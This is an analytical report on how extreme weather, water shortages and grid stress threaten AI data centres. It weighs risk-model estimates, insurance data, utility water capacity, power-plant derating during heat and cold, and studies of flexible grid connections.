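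First Street and XDI also disagree about which places are dangerous. First Street ranks Johor, in Malaysia, as the riskiest of its 97 markets, but XDI rates none of Malaysia's 18 planned sites at high risk of damage. Heat may explain part of the difference, since XDI does rate Malaysia as high risk for heat disruption. Stockholm, Copenhagen and Oslo are among First Street's ten safest markets, while XDI considers 12% of planned sites in both Norway and Finland high risk, mostly because of rainwater flooding. With the advanced design, that share falls to zero in both countries. An investor would learn more from XDI about whether a building in Oslo needs better drainage, and more from First Street about how cooling costs in Oslo and Johor compare.

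Both companies had reason to prefer a large headline number. First Street offers demonstrations of its software in the press release for its study, *79% of Global Data Center Capacity Faces Elevated Climate Risk* (2026), and XDI offers clients a fuller analysis. That doesn't make their models wrong, but First Street led with the measure that counts whole markets, and XDI based its headline count on the weaker design.

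### The tenfold rise in disruption risk

XDI also estimated how often failures outside data centres would stop them from operating. It used the real details of 138 existing and planned data centres in Europe, treated as an imaginary investor's portfolio, and calculated the share of the year for which weather would make each one unavailable. The average share was ten times as high when XDI included failures in local power, water, telecoms and roads, disruption to the regional economy, and shortages from suppliers.

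The average loss was close to 2%, apparently with everything included. If all of that were downtime, each site would be down for about seven days a year, yet fewer than half of the operators in Uptime's 2026 survey reported an outage with any impact in three years. XDI also describes the 2% as a loss of productivity or revenue, so much of it may come from late supplies and lost business while the servers keep running. A strong building can fail along with the grid around it, but the factor of ten comes from one model of one European portfolio and isn't a measured rate for data centres worldwide.

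### Putting a price on the damage

The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* estimates that climate hazards could add $81 billion a year to data centres' costs by 2035 and $168 billion a year by 2065. The $3.3 trillion in the title is the cumulative cost to 2055. Extreme heat accounts for more than two-thirds of that total, followed by drought and water stress. The costs include extra cooling, lost revenue, repairs and lower staff productivity. The analysis covers only data centres operating today, assumes a high-emissions future and uses data from S&P, which sells climate-risk data.

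The 2035 figure for the extra cost of climate hazards looks high. It is twice the cost of all the electricity data centres used in 2025, which would be about $39 billion at 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The later figures are even harder to interpret, because owners will replace the chips and cooling equipment in today's buildings several times before 2055.

Allianz Commercial's *The data center construction boom* gives a much smaller total, a loss of about $388 billion in the value of the world's existing data centres before any adaptation. The figure is discounted, so a dollar lost in 2050 counts for much less than a dollar lost now, which explains some of the difference. The loss is still large, at 38% of the assets' value.

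Higher costs do not necessarily mean less computing. According to Swiss Re's *Time to build* (2026), the five largest US cloud companies planned to spend $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. They could pay their share of an $81 billion bill spread across all the world's data centres much more easily than they could replace a lost shipment of chips.

### The next decade and the year 2100

Weather in a single year can differ from the long-term trend by more than the trend itself moves in several years. The El Niño of 2026, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts heat and rainfall around the world, is the strongest since records began in 1950. The Straits Times' *Supersized El Niño to persist into 2027, prolonging extreme weather risk* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization is almost certain it will last through March 2027. In November the average global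 temperature was more than 2.05°C above the pre-industrial level, and National Herald's *El Nino effects likely to persist until May 2027* (2026) reports that many climate models had not projected such warmth until seven or eight years later. Temperatures should fall back towards the trend when El Niño fades. Until then, data centres face conditions that may be ordinary by the mid-2030s.

Losses also vary widely. Insured losses from natural catastrophes came to $42 billion in the first half of 2026, less than half the figure for the same months of 2025, according to Swiss Re data in Argus Media (2026). The long-term trend is a rise of 5 to 7% a year after inflation. At 6%, losses would be about 70% higher in 2035 than in 2026, a smaller difference than that between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Verisk (2026), a company that models catastrophes for insurers, attributes the rise in expected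 losses partly to higher rebuilding costs and construction in dangerous places, so climate change does not account for the whole trend.

XDI's projections for 2100 are much worse, with average damage risk rising by 86% for planned US sites and more than tripling in South-East Asia, though from a low base in many places. XDI uses a very high emissions scenario, RCP 8.5, as a stress test. If the US increase were spread evenly over the period, only about ten percentage points of it would come by 2035. The choice of scenario also matters little by then, because different emissions paths take decades to produce very different temperatures.

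XDI's 2025 study covered almost 9,000 operating and planned data centres and eight hazards, according to IT-Online. CarbonCopy reports that the share of Asia-Pacific sites at high risk of damage would rise from just over one in ten in 2025 to just over one in eight by 2050, or roughly one percentage point per decade. The risk from heat may grow faster. In its 2026 study, XDI expects the risk of heat disruption to grow very quickly by 2050 in France and most of South-East Asia.

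Construction will raise the total exposure much sooner than climate change will. Swiss Re cites a forecast that the data-centre sector will grow by 14% a year to 2030. At that rate, if developers kept choosing sites as they do now, the capacity in dangerous places would double in a little over five years, even without further climate change. For AI in the next decade, existing hazards, the occasional very bad year and the choice of site matter far more than the climate of 2100. A bank making a 30-year loan against a building has more reason to consider the climate of the 2050s.

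### What insurers have paid for

Insurance claims are better evidence than exposure maps because they record damage that has already happened. Severe weather causes about a third of Zurich's losses on US data centres under construction. It has been the leading cause for three years, and before that it wasn't among the top three. ENR reports that Zurich insured more than 500 data-centre projects in five years, so the sample is fairly large, but a few events can dominate the losses. In 2025, a tornado at one data-centre site was a leading cause of loss in Zurich's whole construction portfolio.

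The change partly reflects what Zurich insures and where. The average value of its data-centre projects has risen from about $150 million five years ago to $3 billion now. In 2026, 64% of US capacity under construction is outside traditional hubs such as northern Virginia, often in places with more tornadoes and hail. According to 许's *极端天气成AI数据中心新威胁*, Patrick McBride, who runs Zurich's international construction business, told CNBC that weather records are often sparse in these areas because so little was built there before. That makes it harder to price the risk fairly.

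Zurich's finding applies only to data centres under construction, although Bove omits the word "construction" when reporting it. Allianz analysed 221 data-centre claims worth about €677 million, mostly from Europe and North America, and found that fire caused well over half the losses by value, followed by natural catastrophes. Half-built sites are more vulnerable to weather because their roofs are unfinished and equipment is stored outdoors or in unheated rooms.

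Swiss Re, citing the broker Aon, expects yearly premiums for insuring data centres to rise from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion by 2030. In a later report, it estimates cumulative premiums of $91 billion by 2030, or between $80 billion and $105 billion depending on how much companies build. These forecasts are weak evidence of whether the weather is getting more dangerous, because they mostly reflect the growing value of the buildings and equipment, and the policies cover fire, liability and builders' defaults as well as storms.

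### Is cover for the largest sites running short?

The largest insurance packages cover up to $8.5 billion, for projects worth as much as $25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. That leaves about two-thirds of the value of the most expensive projects uninsured. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) puts the uninsured share of large campuses at up to half. Individual insurers will take on only a few billion dollars of risk at one site, while Meta expects its campus in north-east Louisiana to cost more than $50 billion, as Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers* reports.

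Insurance for a campus's full value is in short supply, but owners may not need it. Zurich says a campus often has many buildings far apart, so one event is unlikely to destroy them all. It prefers to insure the largest loss that engineers consider realistic. Swiss Re agrees that probable losses are much lower than full value and considers the largest sites fundamentally insurable. But it warns that a tornado can cross a campus and hit several buildings, whereas the usual estimate for a fire or other accident assumes damage to only one. If engineers rely on that estimate, they could set the insured amount too low.

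Many ordinary insurance policies pay for an interruption only if physical damage caused it, so a site that shut down for two days to protect its chips from heat might receive nothing. An executive at the broker Howden called outages "a huge uninsured gap" in The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac* (2026).

Amazon or Microsoft can pay for a lot of damage themselves, and many technology companies choose to do so. Developers that depend on loans have less choice, because lenders often want insurance for the full cost of construction. Allianz says many large projects need comprehensive cover to get finance. If insurers can't provide that much cover, a developer may have to accept a more expensive loan, find a partner with more money or build in smaller stages. Kelly Kinzer, Zurich's global head of construction insurance, says it is too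 early to know how much the shortage of insurance will limit the building of AI data centres.

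## When does water shortage limit data centres?

Water shortage limits a data centre when the site relies on evaporative cooling and the local utility can't deliver enough water on the hottest days. Insurance claims contain little information about drought because it doesn't damage the building.

### The worst day of a dry year

National totals make the problem look small. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centres will withdraw 0.6 to 1.1% of the public water supply in 2030 if they use as much water per unit of computing energy as they did in 2024. Data centres evaporate about three-quarters of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for the average customer, so their share of the water consumed would be higher, at 4 to 7%.

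The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and moving water long distances between them is rarely practical. Each system has to treat and pump enough water for its day of highest demand. That day usually comes in a hot, dry spell, when cooling systems and gardens need more water and rivers are low. Even with a full reservoir, a system may not meet that demand, because its treatment works and pipes have a maximum daily output.

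The peaking factor is a customer's highest daily water use divided by its average daily use. Han and colleagues estimate that it is 3 to 10 for data centres, though this varies considerably by design, compared with a typical 1.5 to 2.5 for other users of public water. Sites with conventional cooling towers, which evaporate water all year, have a factor of a little over 2. Sites that use dry cooling for most of the year and add evaporation in hot weather often exceed 6.

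In an extreme case, Microsoft requested a peak supply of 2.6 million litres a day for a site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that would use about 87,000 litres on an average day, a peaking factor of 30. The average equals the use of about 77 American households, and the peak that of about 2,300. A company can therefore greatly reduce a site's yearly water use and still need pipes large enough to meet its peak demand.

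Few operators publish daily figures, so some of these peaking factors are estimates. Han and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6.5 for a data centre in West Des Moines, Iowa. They took the utility's monthly records, in which the highest month was 4.3 times the average, and multiplied that ratio by 1.5, a regulatory minimum for converting average use to the busiest day. More direct evidence comes from northern Virginia, where the utility Prince William Water recorded a daily peaking factor of 10 for its data centres in 2024.

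### The river and the pipes

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) presents two indices, one for the river that supplies an area and one for the utility that delivers the water.

The Hydrological Stress Index, from earlier work by Amanambu and others, divides a data centre's withdrawals by the river flow that remains in a drought after 30% is reserved for the environment. For a standard 250 MW data centre, the index is 42.8% at Phoenix, Arizona, and 0.0008% at The Dalles, Oregon, on the Columbia River. The same analysis estimates that drought flow could support at most 175 MW of computing in Phoenix and more than 9,000 gigawatts at The Dalles. These limits are consistent with the index values if data centres may take at most 30% of the remaining flow. The figure for The Dalles is several times the generating capacity of the whole United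 States, so it shows only that the Columbia's flow isn't what limits computing there.

The index for all of Phoenix's data-centre demand combined is 103%. The city can still supply the data centres because canals and reservoirs bring it water from elsewhere, including the Colorado River. A score above 100% is better read as a measure of how much Phoenix depends on those supplies, which are under strain.

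The second index, Water Consumption Impact, is the share of a utility's maximum daily output that one data centre would evaporate on its peak day:

index = (*W* / *K*) × *r* × *PF*

Here *W* is the site's average daily withdrawal, *K* is the utility's maximum daily output, *r* is the fraction of the water that evaporates and *PF* is the peaking factor. For Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, *W* is 4.81 million litres. About 77% of that, or 3.70 million litres, evaporates on an average day. Multiplying by a peaking factor of 6.3 gives 23.3 million litres on the peak day. The utility can deliver at most 17.4 million litres a day, so the index is 134%.

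| Site | Average withdrawal (million litres a day) | Peaking factor | Utility's capacity (million litres a day) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana (Meta) | 4.8 | 6.3 | 17 | 134% |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa (Google) | 14.6 | 6.5 | 114 | 60% |
| Mayes County, Oklahoma (Google) | 11.5 | 2.5, assumed | 38 | 57% |
| The Dalles, Oregon (Google) | 4.8 | 2.2 | 17 | 49% |
| Douglas County, Georgia (Google) | 4.6 | 2.5, assumed | 30 | 31% |
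| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 0.09 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Botetourt County, Virginia (Google) | 7.6 | 2.5, assumed | 106 | 14% |
| Midlothian, Texas (Google) | 2.3 | 2.5, assumed | 136 | 3.5% |
| Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | 3.8 | 4.5, assumed | 977 | 1.3% |
| Henderson, Nevada (Google) | 3.7 | 2.5, assumed | 3,407 | 0.2% |

The Lebanon result compares demand expected in 2031, rather than current water use, with the utility's capacity today. Its peaking factor of 6.3 comes from dividing the 30.3 million litres a day that Meta has reserved for the finished campus by an estimate of the campus's average use. The index falls to 25% when measured against the 94.6 million litres a day of new supply planned for the area.

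The formula also understates how much water the pipes must carry, because it counts only the water that evaporates rather than everything the site withdraws. Measured by withdrawals, the finished Lebanon campus would need 174% of today's capacity, or 32% of the new supply.

Some of the other inputs are also weakly supported. Six of the ten peaking factors are assumptions. The factor for Council Bluffs comes from the data centre in West Des Moines, which a different utility supplies. Using the factor of 2.5 assumed for most of the other Google sites would lower the Council Bluffs index from 60% to 23%. For Botetourt County, Akinade and colleagues treat Google's reserved capacity as its average use and multiply it by 2.5, which probably overstates the peak.

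These errors can't explain such a wide range, though. Most of it comes from differences in the size of the utilities. Henderson's supplier can deliver about 200 times as much water as Lebanon's. Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres, yet on their peak day they evaporate only about 1.9% of what the region's three main utilities can deliver. The Dalles has a small waterworks, even though it is on an enormous river.

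Counts of data centres in dry regions don't show whether those data centres evaporate any water or whether the local pipes can carry more. Akinade and colleagues cite an S&P Global estimate that 43% of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress, rising to 45% by the 2050s, and a study that puts 72% of Chinese data-centre capacity in water-scarce regions. But water stress compares demand with renewable supply across a whole river basin.

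### How much water can utilities spare?

Han and colleagues compare data centres' water needs with a utility's spare capacity, which is a stricter test than total capacity because existing customers come first. They estimate that cooling 100 MW of servers by evaporation requires 1.9 million to 9.5 million litres of water capacity a day, and more in very hot places. US water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 3.2 million litres a day to spare on their day of highest demand. Systems serving more than 500,000 people had an average of 36 million to spare, while a gigawatt of servers would need 19 million to 95 million.

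The figures for spare capacity come from a 2006 survey, the latest of its kind. Han and colleagues argue that spare capacity has probably changed little since then, because utilities usually expand in step with population. Evidence from California supports this view, since over half of the state's urban water suppliers reported no annual surplus in 2025.

Low water use can result from a shortage. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres with about 4,000 MW of servers drew at most 41 million litres a day in 2024, because most rely on dry cooling. If they had all used evaporation, they would have needed roughly 76 million to 189 million litres a day. The utility had less than 114 million to spare in 2022. Limited water was probably only part of the reason for choosing dry cooling, since many of the servers can tolerate warmer air. But a survey of water use would count these sites as needing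 very little, even though some might have used much more if it had been available.

### What dry cooling costs in electricity

A data centre that can't get enough water can usually switch to dry cooling, but this takes extra electricity just when the grid is under most strain.

Amazon says that evaporative cooling at its planned campuses in Louisiana will reduce electricity demand by 25 to 35% at the summer peak. Han and colleagues quote this as a share of the site's electricity, while Akinade and colleagues apply it to cooling power alone, which would make the saving smaller. In a separate calculation, Han and colleagues assume that dry cooling adds 15 MW of demand for every 100 MW of servers.

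Suppose a site has a 110 MW electricity supply. With evaporative cooling, it can run 100 MW of servers and use the other 10 MW to cool them. The table shows what would happen in the hottest hours if the site used dry cooling instead.

| Assumption | Extra electricity per 100 MW of servers | Servers the site can run |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation saves 25–35% of cooling power | 3–5 MW | 95–97 MW |
| Dry cooling adds 15 MW per 100 MW of servers | 15 MW | 88 MW |
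| Evaporation saves 25–35% of the site's electricity | 37–59 MW | 65–75 MW |

The middle row looks the most realistic for a modern site. One company has two data centres in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporative cooling uses 6 to 10% more electricity per unit of computing over the year than the other. The difference should be larger in the hottest hours, but probably not several times larger.

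Cutting computing by 12% during the hottest hours has a small effect on the year's output. Microsoft expects its Wisconsin site to need water for at most 480 hours a year. If a site lost 12% of its computing for that long, it would lose about 0.7% of the year's total. The loss is much greater if a company installs only as many servers as it can power in the hottest hour, because it then gives up 12% of its potential computing all year.

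Providing water to cool a data centre can cost less than adding generators to power dry cooling, but not always. Han and colleagues estimate that the water capacity to cool 100 MW of servers would cost $12.5 million to $62.5 million. Generators to cover the extra demand from dry cooling would cost $37 million to $71 million, assuming operators reserve twice as much power as they use on average.

### Projects that water has changed

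In 2025, a developer asked for about 22.7 million litres of water a day for a data centre in Newton County, Georgia, and the water authority couldn't supply it. Akinade and colleagues list the project as blocked, but the failed request doesn't show that the developer abandoned it. The developer could have redesigned the data centre to use dry cooling.

Lebanon is short of treatment works and pipes, which may delay Meta's one-gigawatt campus. The new waterworks will take roughly six years, and Meta's full water allocation won't be available until 2031. Akinade and colleagues count this as a delay of more than six years, but Meta can open parts of the campus earlier and expects to use no cooling water for most of the year. Han and colleagues say more cautiously that the site may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031. If so, the limit should apply mainly in hot weather.

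Vantage paid to solve a similar problem in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where it is developing a Stargate site for OpenAI and Oracle. The town had less than 7.6 million litres of water a day to spare when Vantage requested 4.5 million. The request led to an upgrade that cost Vantage more than $100 million. Early reports said the water was for cooling, but Vantage later said it was for fighting fires.

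Google planned a data centre in Uruguay that would have used up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. After the country's worst drought in seven decades and public protests, the company switched the design to air cooling and won approval. It is hard to tell whether the drought alone would have led Google to change the design.

In Chile, an environmental court partly overturned Google's permit in 2024. The ruling was a serious setback, but a partial reversal doesn't by itself end a project or prove that the local utility lacked water.

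Local rules can stop data centres from using water that the utility has the capacity to deliver. Google's site in Henderson, southern Nevada, has the lowest utility index of the ten sites, at 0.2%, but the region has banned evaporative cooling in new developments. New data centres there have to use dry cooling even if the treatment works have spare capacity. The ban presumably reflects concern about the water source, since the pipes could carry the water.

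Broader counts of blocked or delayed data-centre projects don't separate those that lacked water from the rest. The campaign group Food & Water Watch, for example, puts the value of such projects in the US at $64 billion, a total that Akinade and colleagues cite as evidence of local opposition.

### Can companies avoid the problem cheaply?

There is a good case that water is a small constraint, largely because cooling has improved. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a design that cools chips with liquid supplied at 45°C. A dry cooler can cool the liquid to that temperature as long as the outdoor air is no hotter than about 40°C, as it is in most climates for most of the year. The site then needs neither evaporation nor refrigeration, so it can save water without using much more electricity. Filling the closed loops for a 100 MW site takes about as much water as a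 handful of American homes use indoors in a year.

Some alarming estimates of data centres' water use also have little to do with cooling. Masanet found that an estimate could change about 24-fold depending on which methods from published US studies were used. Many of these studies include water used to generate electricity, and how they treat hydropower can greatly change the result. US hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if analysts attribute all evaporation from reservoirs to electricity, but about 4 litres if they subtract the evaporation that would have happened without the dam and divide the rest among the reservoir's uses. Neither figure indicates whether a town has enough water to supply a data centre in summer.

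The cost of new water capacity is modest by the industry's standards. Han and colleagues value the new capacity that US data centres will need by 2030 at $7 billion to $58 billion if water use per unit of computing energy stays constant. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the five largest US cloud companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. At Lebanon, the campus's share of the new water and wastewater works is about $270 million, under 3% of the campus's total cost of more than $10 billion.

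The cases support the claim that water is cheap compared with the cost of a data centre, but they give less support to the claim that water use is easy to avoid. Meta reserved 30.3 million litres a day for its Lebanon campus, even though the campus will use closed-loop liquid cooling. One reason may be that liquid-cooled AI racks commonly release 20% or more of their heat into the air, and removing that heat requires colder water than cooling the chips does. Meta may also have reserved more than it expects to use, in case of an extreme heatwave or a design change.

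Storage tanks, which Masanet suggests as a way to reduce peak demand, are more practical for a hot afternoon than for a hot month. A site that needs 3.8 million litres a day would use 114 million litres in 30 days, enough to fill about 45 Olympic swimming pools. A tank would have to hold only the water the utility couldn't deliver, but if that were half the total, it would still need to hold 57 million litres.

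Water is most likely to limit computing where power is also short, because dry cooling then leaves less electricity for the servers. So far, a lack of water has been easier to work around than a lack of power. Google changed its cooling in Uruguay and the Port Washington developer paid for an upgrade, whereas a site without electricity can't run at all. Waiting for a new water source is seldom attractive, since it can take 20 years, many times longer than building the data centre. The cases so far don't support the consultancy E3's forecast, cited by Han and colleagues, that within five years water will matter more than access to power in choosing data-centre sites.

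## How do weather and drought affect the electricity that data centres need?

During extreme weather, homes and businesses use more electricity, while power stations produce less and transmission lines carry less. A data centre may then lose its supply, or the grid operator may ask it to use less.

### Why supply falls when demand rises

Heat raises electricity demand mainly through air conditioning. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that cooling demand in buildings will grow by 1,700 terawatt-hours by 2035. According to CursDeGuvernare's *AIE*, intense heatwaves would add another 700 terawatt-hours, which is more than all data centres used in 2025.

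A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air. Hot air is thinner, so the turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15°C, and output typically falls by 0.5 to 0.9% for each degree above that, or by 10 to 18% at 35°C. Grid planners allow for this loss by using lower summer ratings, so they lose more power than expected only when the weather is hotter than they assumed.

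Coal and nuclear power stations use water, often from a river, to condense steam. Warmer water usually reduces their output by well under 1% per degree, but legal limits on river temperature can force much larger cuts. Suppose a station may not warm a river above 28°C. If the river arrives at 26°C instead of 22°C, the station can warm it by only two degrees instead of six. At the same flow, it can then release only a third as much heat, so it must cut its output by about two-thirds. The French utility EDF shut a reactor at Golfech during the heatwave of mid-2025 because the Garonne was too warm.

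Power lines also carry less electricity in hot weather. Current heats the wire, and a wire that gets too hot sags towards the ground. The heat produced rises with the square of the current, while the heat lost depends on how much hotter the wire is than the air. A wire with a 75°C limit can be 50 degrees hotter than the air on a 25°C day but only 35 degrees hotter on a 40°C day. Ignoring sun and wind, the safe current on the hotter day is √(35/50), or 84%, of that on the cooler day.

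Drought cuts hydropower output by reducing both the flow of water and the height it falls. If the flow drops by 30% and a low reservoir reduces the height by 10%, output drops by 37%. Low rivers can also leave the cooling intakes of other power stations dry.

In severe cold, gas is often the weakest part of the electricity supply. Raw gas contains water, which can freeze and block equipment at the well. Instruments and pipes at power stations can freeze too. Homes also burn more gas for heating, and they usually get priority for pipeline supplies. If a power cut then stops the electric pumps that move the gas, more power stations run short of fuel.

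These failures coincide because they have the same cause. If ten power stations each have a 5% chance of failing on an ordinary day, independently of one another, the chance of losing three or more at once is about 1%. If a freeze raises each station's chance of failing to 20%, the chance of losing three or more rises to 32%, even without counting failures in shared pipelines. Neighbouring regions may have little spare power to send, because a large storm or heatwave affects them too.

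In 2025, drought reduced Iran's hydropower and hot weather raised demand, on a grid already short of generating capacity. The government closed public offices on some days and rationed electricity to steel and cement works. In a shortage, factories often lose power before households, and a large data centre could too.

### The US winter storm of January 2026

Winter Storm Fern hit the grids that supply many of the largest American data centres. At one point, more than a million homes and businesses had lost power, according to Kearney and McLaughlin in *U.S. faces growing risks of power outages due to rising winter demand*. Energy Central reports that most of the damage was to local distribution lines. Large data centres usually connect to the high-voltage network, which held up much better.

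The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, did not ask customers to save power, declared no energy emergency and had no systemwide outages, according to its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). The outage reported at Abilene that month therefore probably began with the site's own cooling equipment rather than a shortage on the grid.

Gas-fired plants in the contiguous United States produced 25% more electricity on 25 January than on the Sunday before, according to Wood Mackenzie. But the Niskanen Center and Grid Strategies found that fossil-fuel plants accounted for most of the generator outages. Both can be true because fossil-fuel plants supply so much of the electricity that they can account for most of the failures and still keep the grid running.

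FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the US and Canadian grids, reviewed Fern and the storm that followed it. They found no significant disruption to the high-voltage network or the gas system, and only moderate falls in gas production. They credited better preparation and federal emergency orders. But NERC's president, Jim Robb, said several problems had "brought the system close to the edge".

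Some of those orders concerned data centres. The first, issued on 24 January, authorised ERCOT to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later the department gave the same authority to PJM, whose grid stretches from Chicago to Virginia, and to Duke Energy in the Carolinas. All three could use it only as a last resort, around the point when they would otherwise start rolling blackouts. PJM and ERCOT did not call on the generators during the storm or immediately afterwards, according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*.

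Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy estimated the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. By comparison, the largest deliberate blackout in US history, in February 2021, cut about 23 GW of demand, according to POWER Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri*. But the 35 GW is spread across the whole country, and the Texas order exempted generators that serve critical needs. Wittenberg's *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (2026) stresses that running diesel engines outside their normal pollution limits also exposes people nearby to dangerous emissions.

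If the generators work, such an order does not interrupt computing, because the data centre keeps running on its own power. A site without generators would have to shut down.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

When grid power fails, a conventional data centre switches within milliseconds to batteries, which usually hold enough energy for several minutes. Diesel generators start within about 10 to 15 seconds and take over the load once they are running steadily. If they fail to start, staff have only the minutes of battery power left to fix them or shut the computers down in an orderly way.

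Many data centres store enough diesel to run their generators for one to three days. A generator burns about 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW data centre would use roughly 650,000 litres a day. To keep running beyond its stored supply, it would need about 22 road tankers a day, each carrying 30,000 litres, perhaps over icy or flooded roads. A gigawatt campus would need more than 200 a day.

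It may not be worth buying as many backup generators for AI training as for other computing, because checkpoints save the work already done. Some AI sites therefore have much less backup power than a bank's data centre and are more likely to shut down in a long blackout.

Data centres that generate their own electricity are exposed to weather in other ways. IEA figures suggest that on-site gas plants may supply 15 to 27 GW of data-centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. These plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, but their turbines produce less power on hot afternoons, when cooling needs the most, and a frozen gas supply could stop them all at once. A site with no grid connection can't make up the shortfall with power from elsewhere.

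### When many data centres leave the grid at once

The switch to batteries protects the computers but can endanger the grid, where supply and demand have to match from second to second. If a large amount of demand vanishes, voltage and frequency rise, and power stations may disconnect to avoid damage. The grid can then go from a surplus of power to a shortage.

In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 60 data centres switched to backup power almost simultaneously, which cut demand on the grid by some 1,500 MW. Many had protection systems that counted the dips and, after several in quick succession, kept the data centre on backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. Grid operators kept the system stable, and there was no wide blackout.

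Lightning, wind and ice cause many such faults, so storms make these dips more frequent. The amount of demand that could be lost is also growing. In 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus alone should draw about one and a half times the demand lost in Virginia. AI computing can also make a data centre's demand swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA.

Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that NERC has since issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, requiring action on these losses. In November 2026, NERC and PJM each sent federal regulators proposals on large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The technical remedy is "ride-through" equipment, which keeps a data centre connected during a short dip or brings its demand back gradually afterwards. Batteries can do this if engineers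 set them up to.

### Cutting large customers first

Texas has made part of the emergency arrangement permanent. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers sites that draw at least 75 MW. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them during a deliberate blackout. When ERCOT expects an emergency, it can also order sites with large backup generators to run them or reduce demand.

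Elsewhere, regulators are working on "non-firm" connections, which give a customer full power except when the grid is under strain. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to develop firm and non-firm services for large customers beside power stations, according to Energy Central. The Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* notes that the energy secretary has also told FERC to standardise how large customers connect across the country.

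High electricity prices alone are unlikely to make AI companies use less power. The benchmark gas price passed $25 per million British thermal units during Fern, about eight times its level shortly afterwards. An efficient gas plant uses about seven million units to produce a megawatt-hour, so the fuel alone would cost about $175. But the chips, servers and networking in a 100 MW site cost $2.5 billion or more. Spread over five years, that is about $570 for every megawatt-hour the servers use. Switching the servers off would therefore waste about three times as much in idle equipment as it would save in fuel.

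### How much room brief cuts could create

Companies have much more reason to accept occasional cuts to their power if doing so gets them connected to the grid sooner. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much new demand the US grid could carry on those terms.

The researchers used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of the country's peak load. They treated each area's highest summer and winter peaks in those years as the most its system could serve. They then added the same new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as load that would have to be cut.

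Suppose an area's limit is 100 GW and new data centres would draw 10 GW. In an hour when other customers use 85 GW, the data centres can draw the full 10 GW. When other customers use 94 GW, only 6 GW is left, so the data centres must cut their use by 4 GW. Norris and colleagues increased the new load until such cuts reached a chosen share of the new load's yearly electricity use.

| Share of yearly electricity cut | New load the grid could carry | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
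|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The new customers would keep at least half their power in 88% of the affected hours, so a battery that could run the whole site for an hour would cover many of the cuts without any loss of computing.

The totals are large because the grid has a lot of idle capacity. Average demand across the 22 areas is only 53% of the peak. But the calculation leaves out transmission, so it doesn't show whether the lines to a particular site have spare capacity. It also ignores how quickly power stations can change their output. Norris and colleagues didn't count the reserve capacity that planners keep above past peaks either, but this omission makes their estimate more cautious.

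The averages obscure much of the effect of extreme weather. A cut of 0.5% averaged over nine years could mean almost no cuts in mild years and several days of large cuts in a severe one. The model also measures shortage only by demand, so it wouldn't register a freeze that disabled a quarter of the power stations while demand stayed below the old peak.

Companies had some experience with flexible demand before the Duke study. Google had reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several US regions, Europe and Taiwan, and a bitcoin miner in Texas had at times cut its demand by 95%. But bitcoin mining is easy to stop, and leaving its machines idle costs much less than leaving AI chips idle.

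Tests on AI work have followed. In Phoenix in May 2025, software from the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours, while protecting the most urgent jobs. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with two US utilities to reduce its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high. The Phoenix test is encouraging but small, since a cluster of that size uses well under a megawatt. A frontier training run also can't slow down a few chips without holding up the rest.

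### Weather compared with the wait for a connection

NERC's recent assessments suggest less risk next season than over the next decade. NERC identified no high-risk regions for summer 2026, which analysts called a reprieve rather than a solution (Larson, 2026, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*). For the winter of 2026–27, it expects demand to rise in 21 of 23 areas, but its supply outlook has improved (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). The main worry is delivering fuel and power where they are needed, because pipelines and transmission are limited in parts of the Midwest, Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).

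NERC's ten-year assessment from January 2026 is more worrying. NERC expects winter peak demand to grow by 245 GW and summer peak demand by 224 GW, mostly because of data centres, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. PJM's reserve margin, its capacity above expected peak demand, would fall from nearly 30% to about 14% by 2030, and the Midwestern grid's would fall from 11% to 4%. With so little spare capacity, a storm that the grid withstood in 2026 could cause blackouts in 2030. These projections use mid-2025 data, and slow connections may keep some of the expected data centres off the grid.

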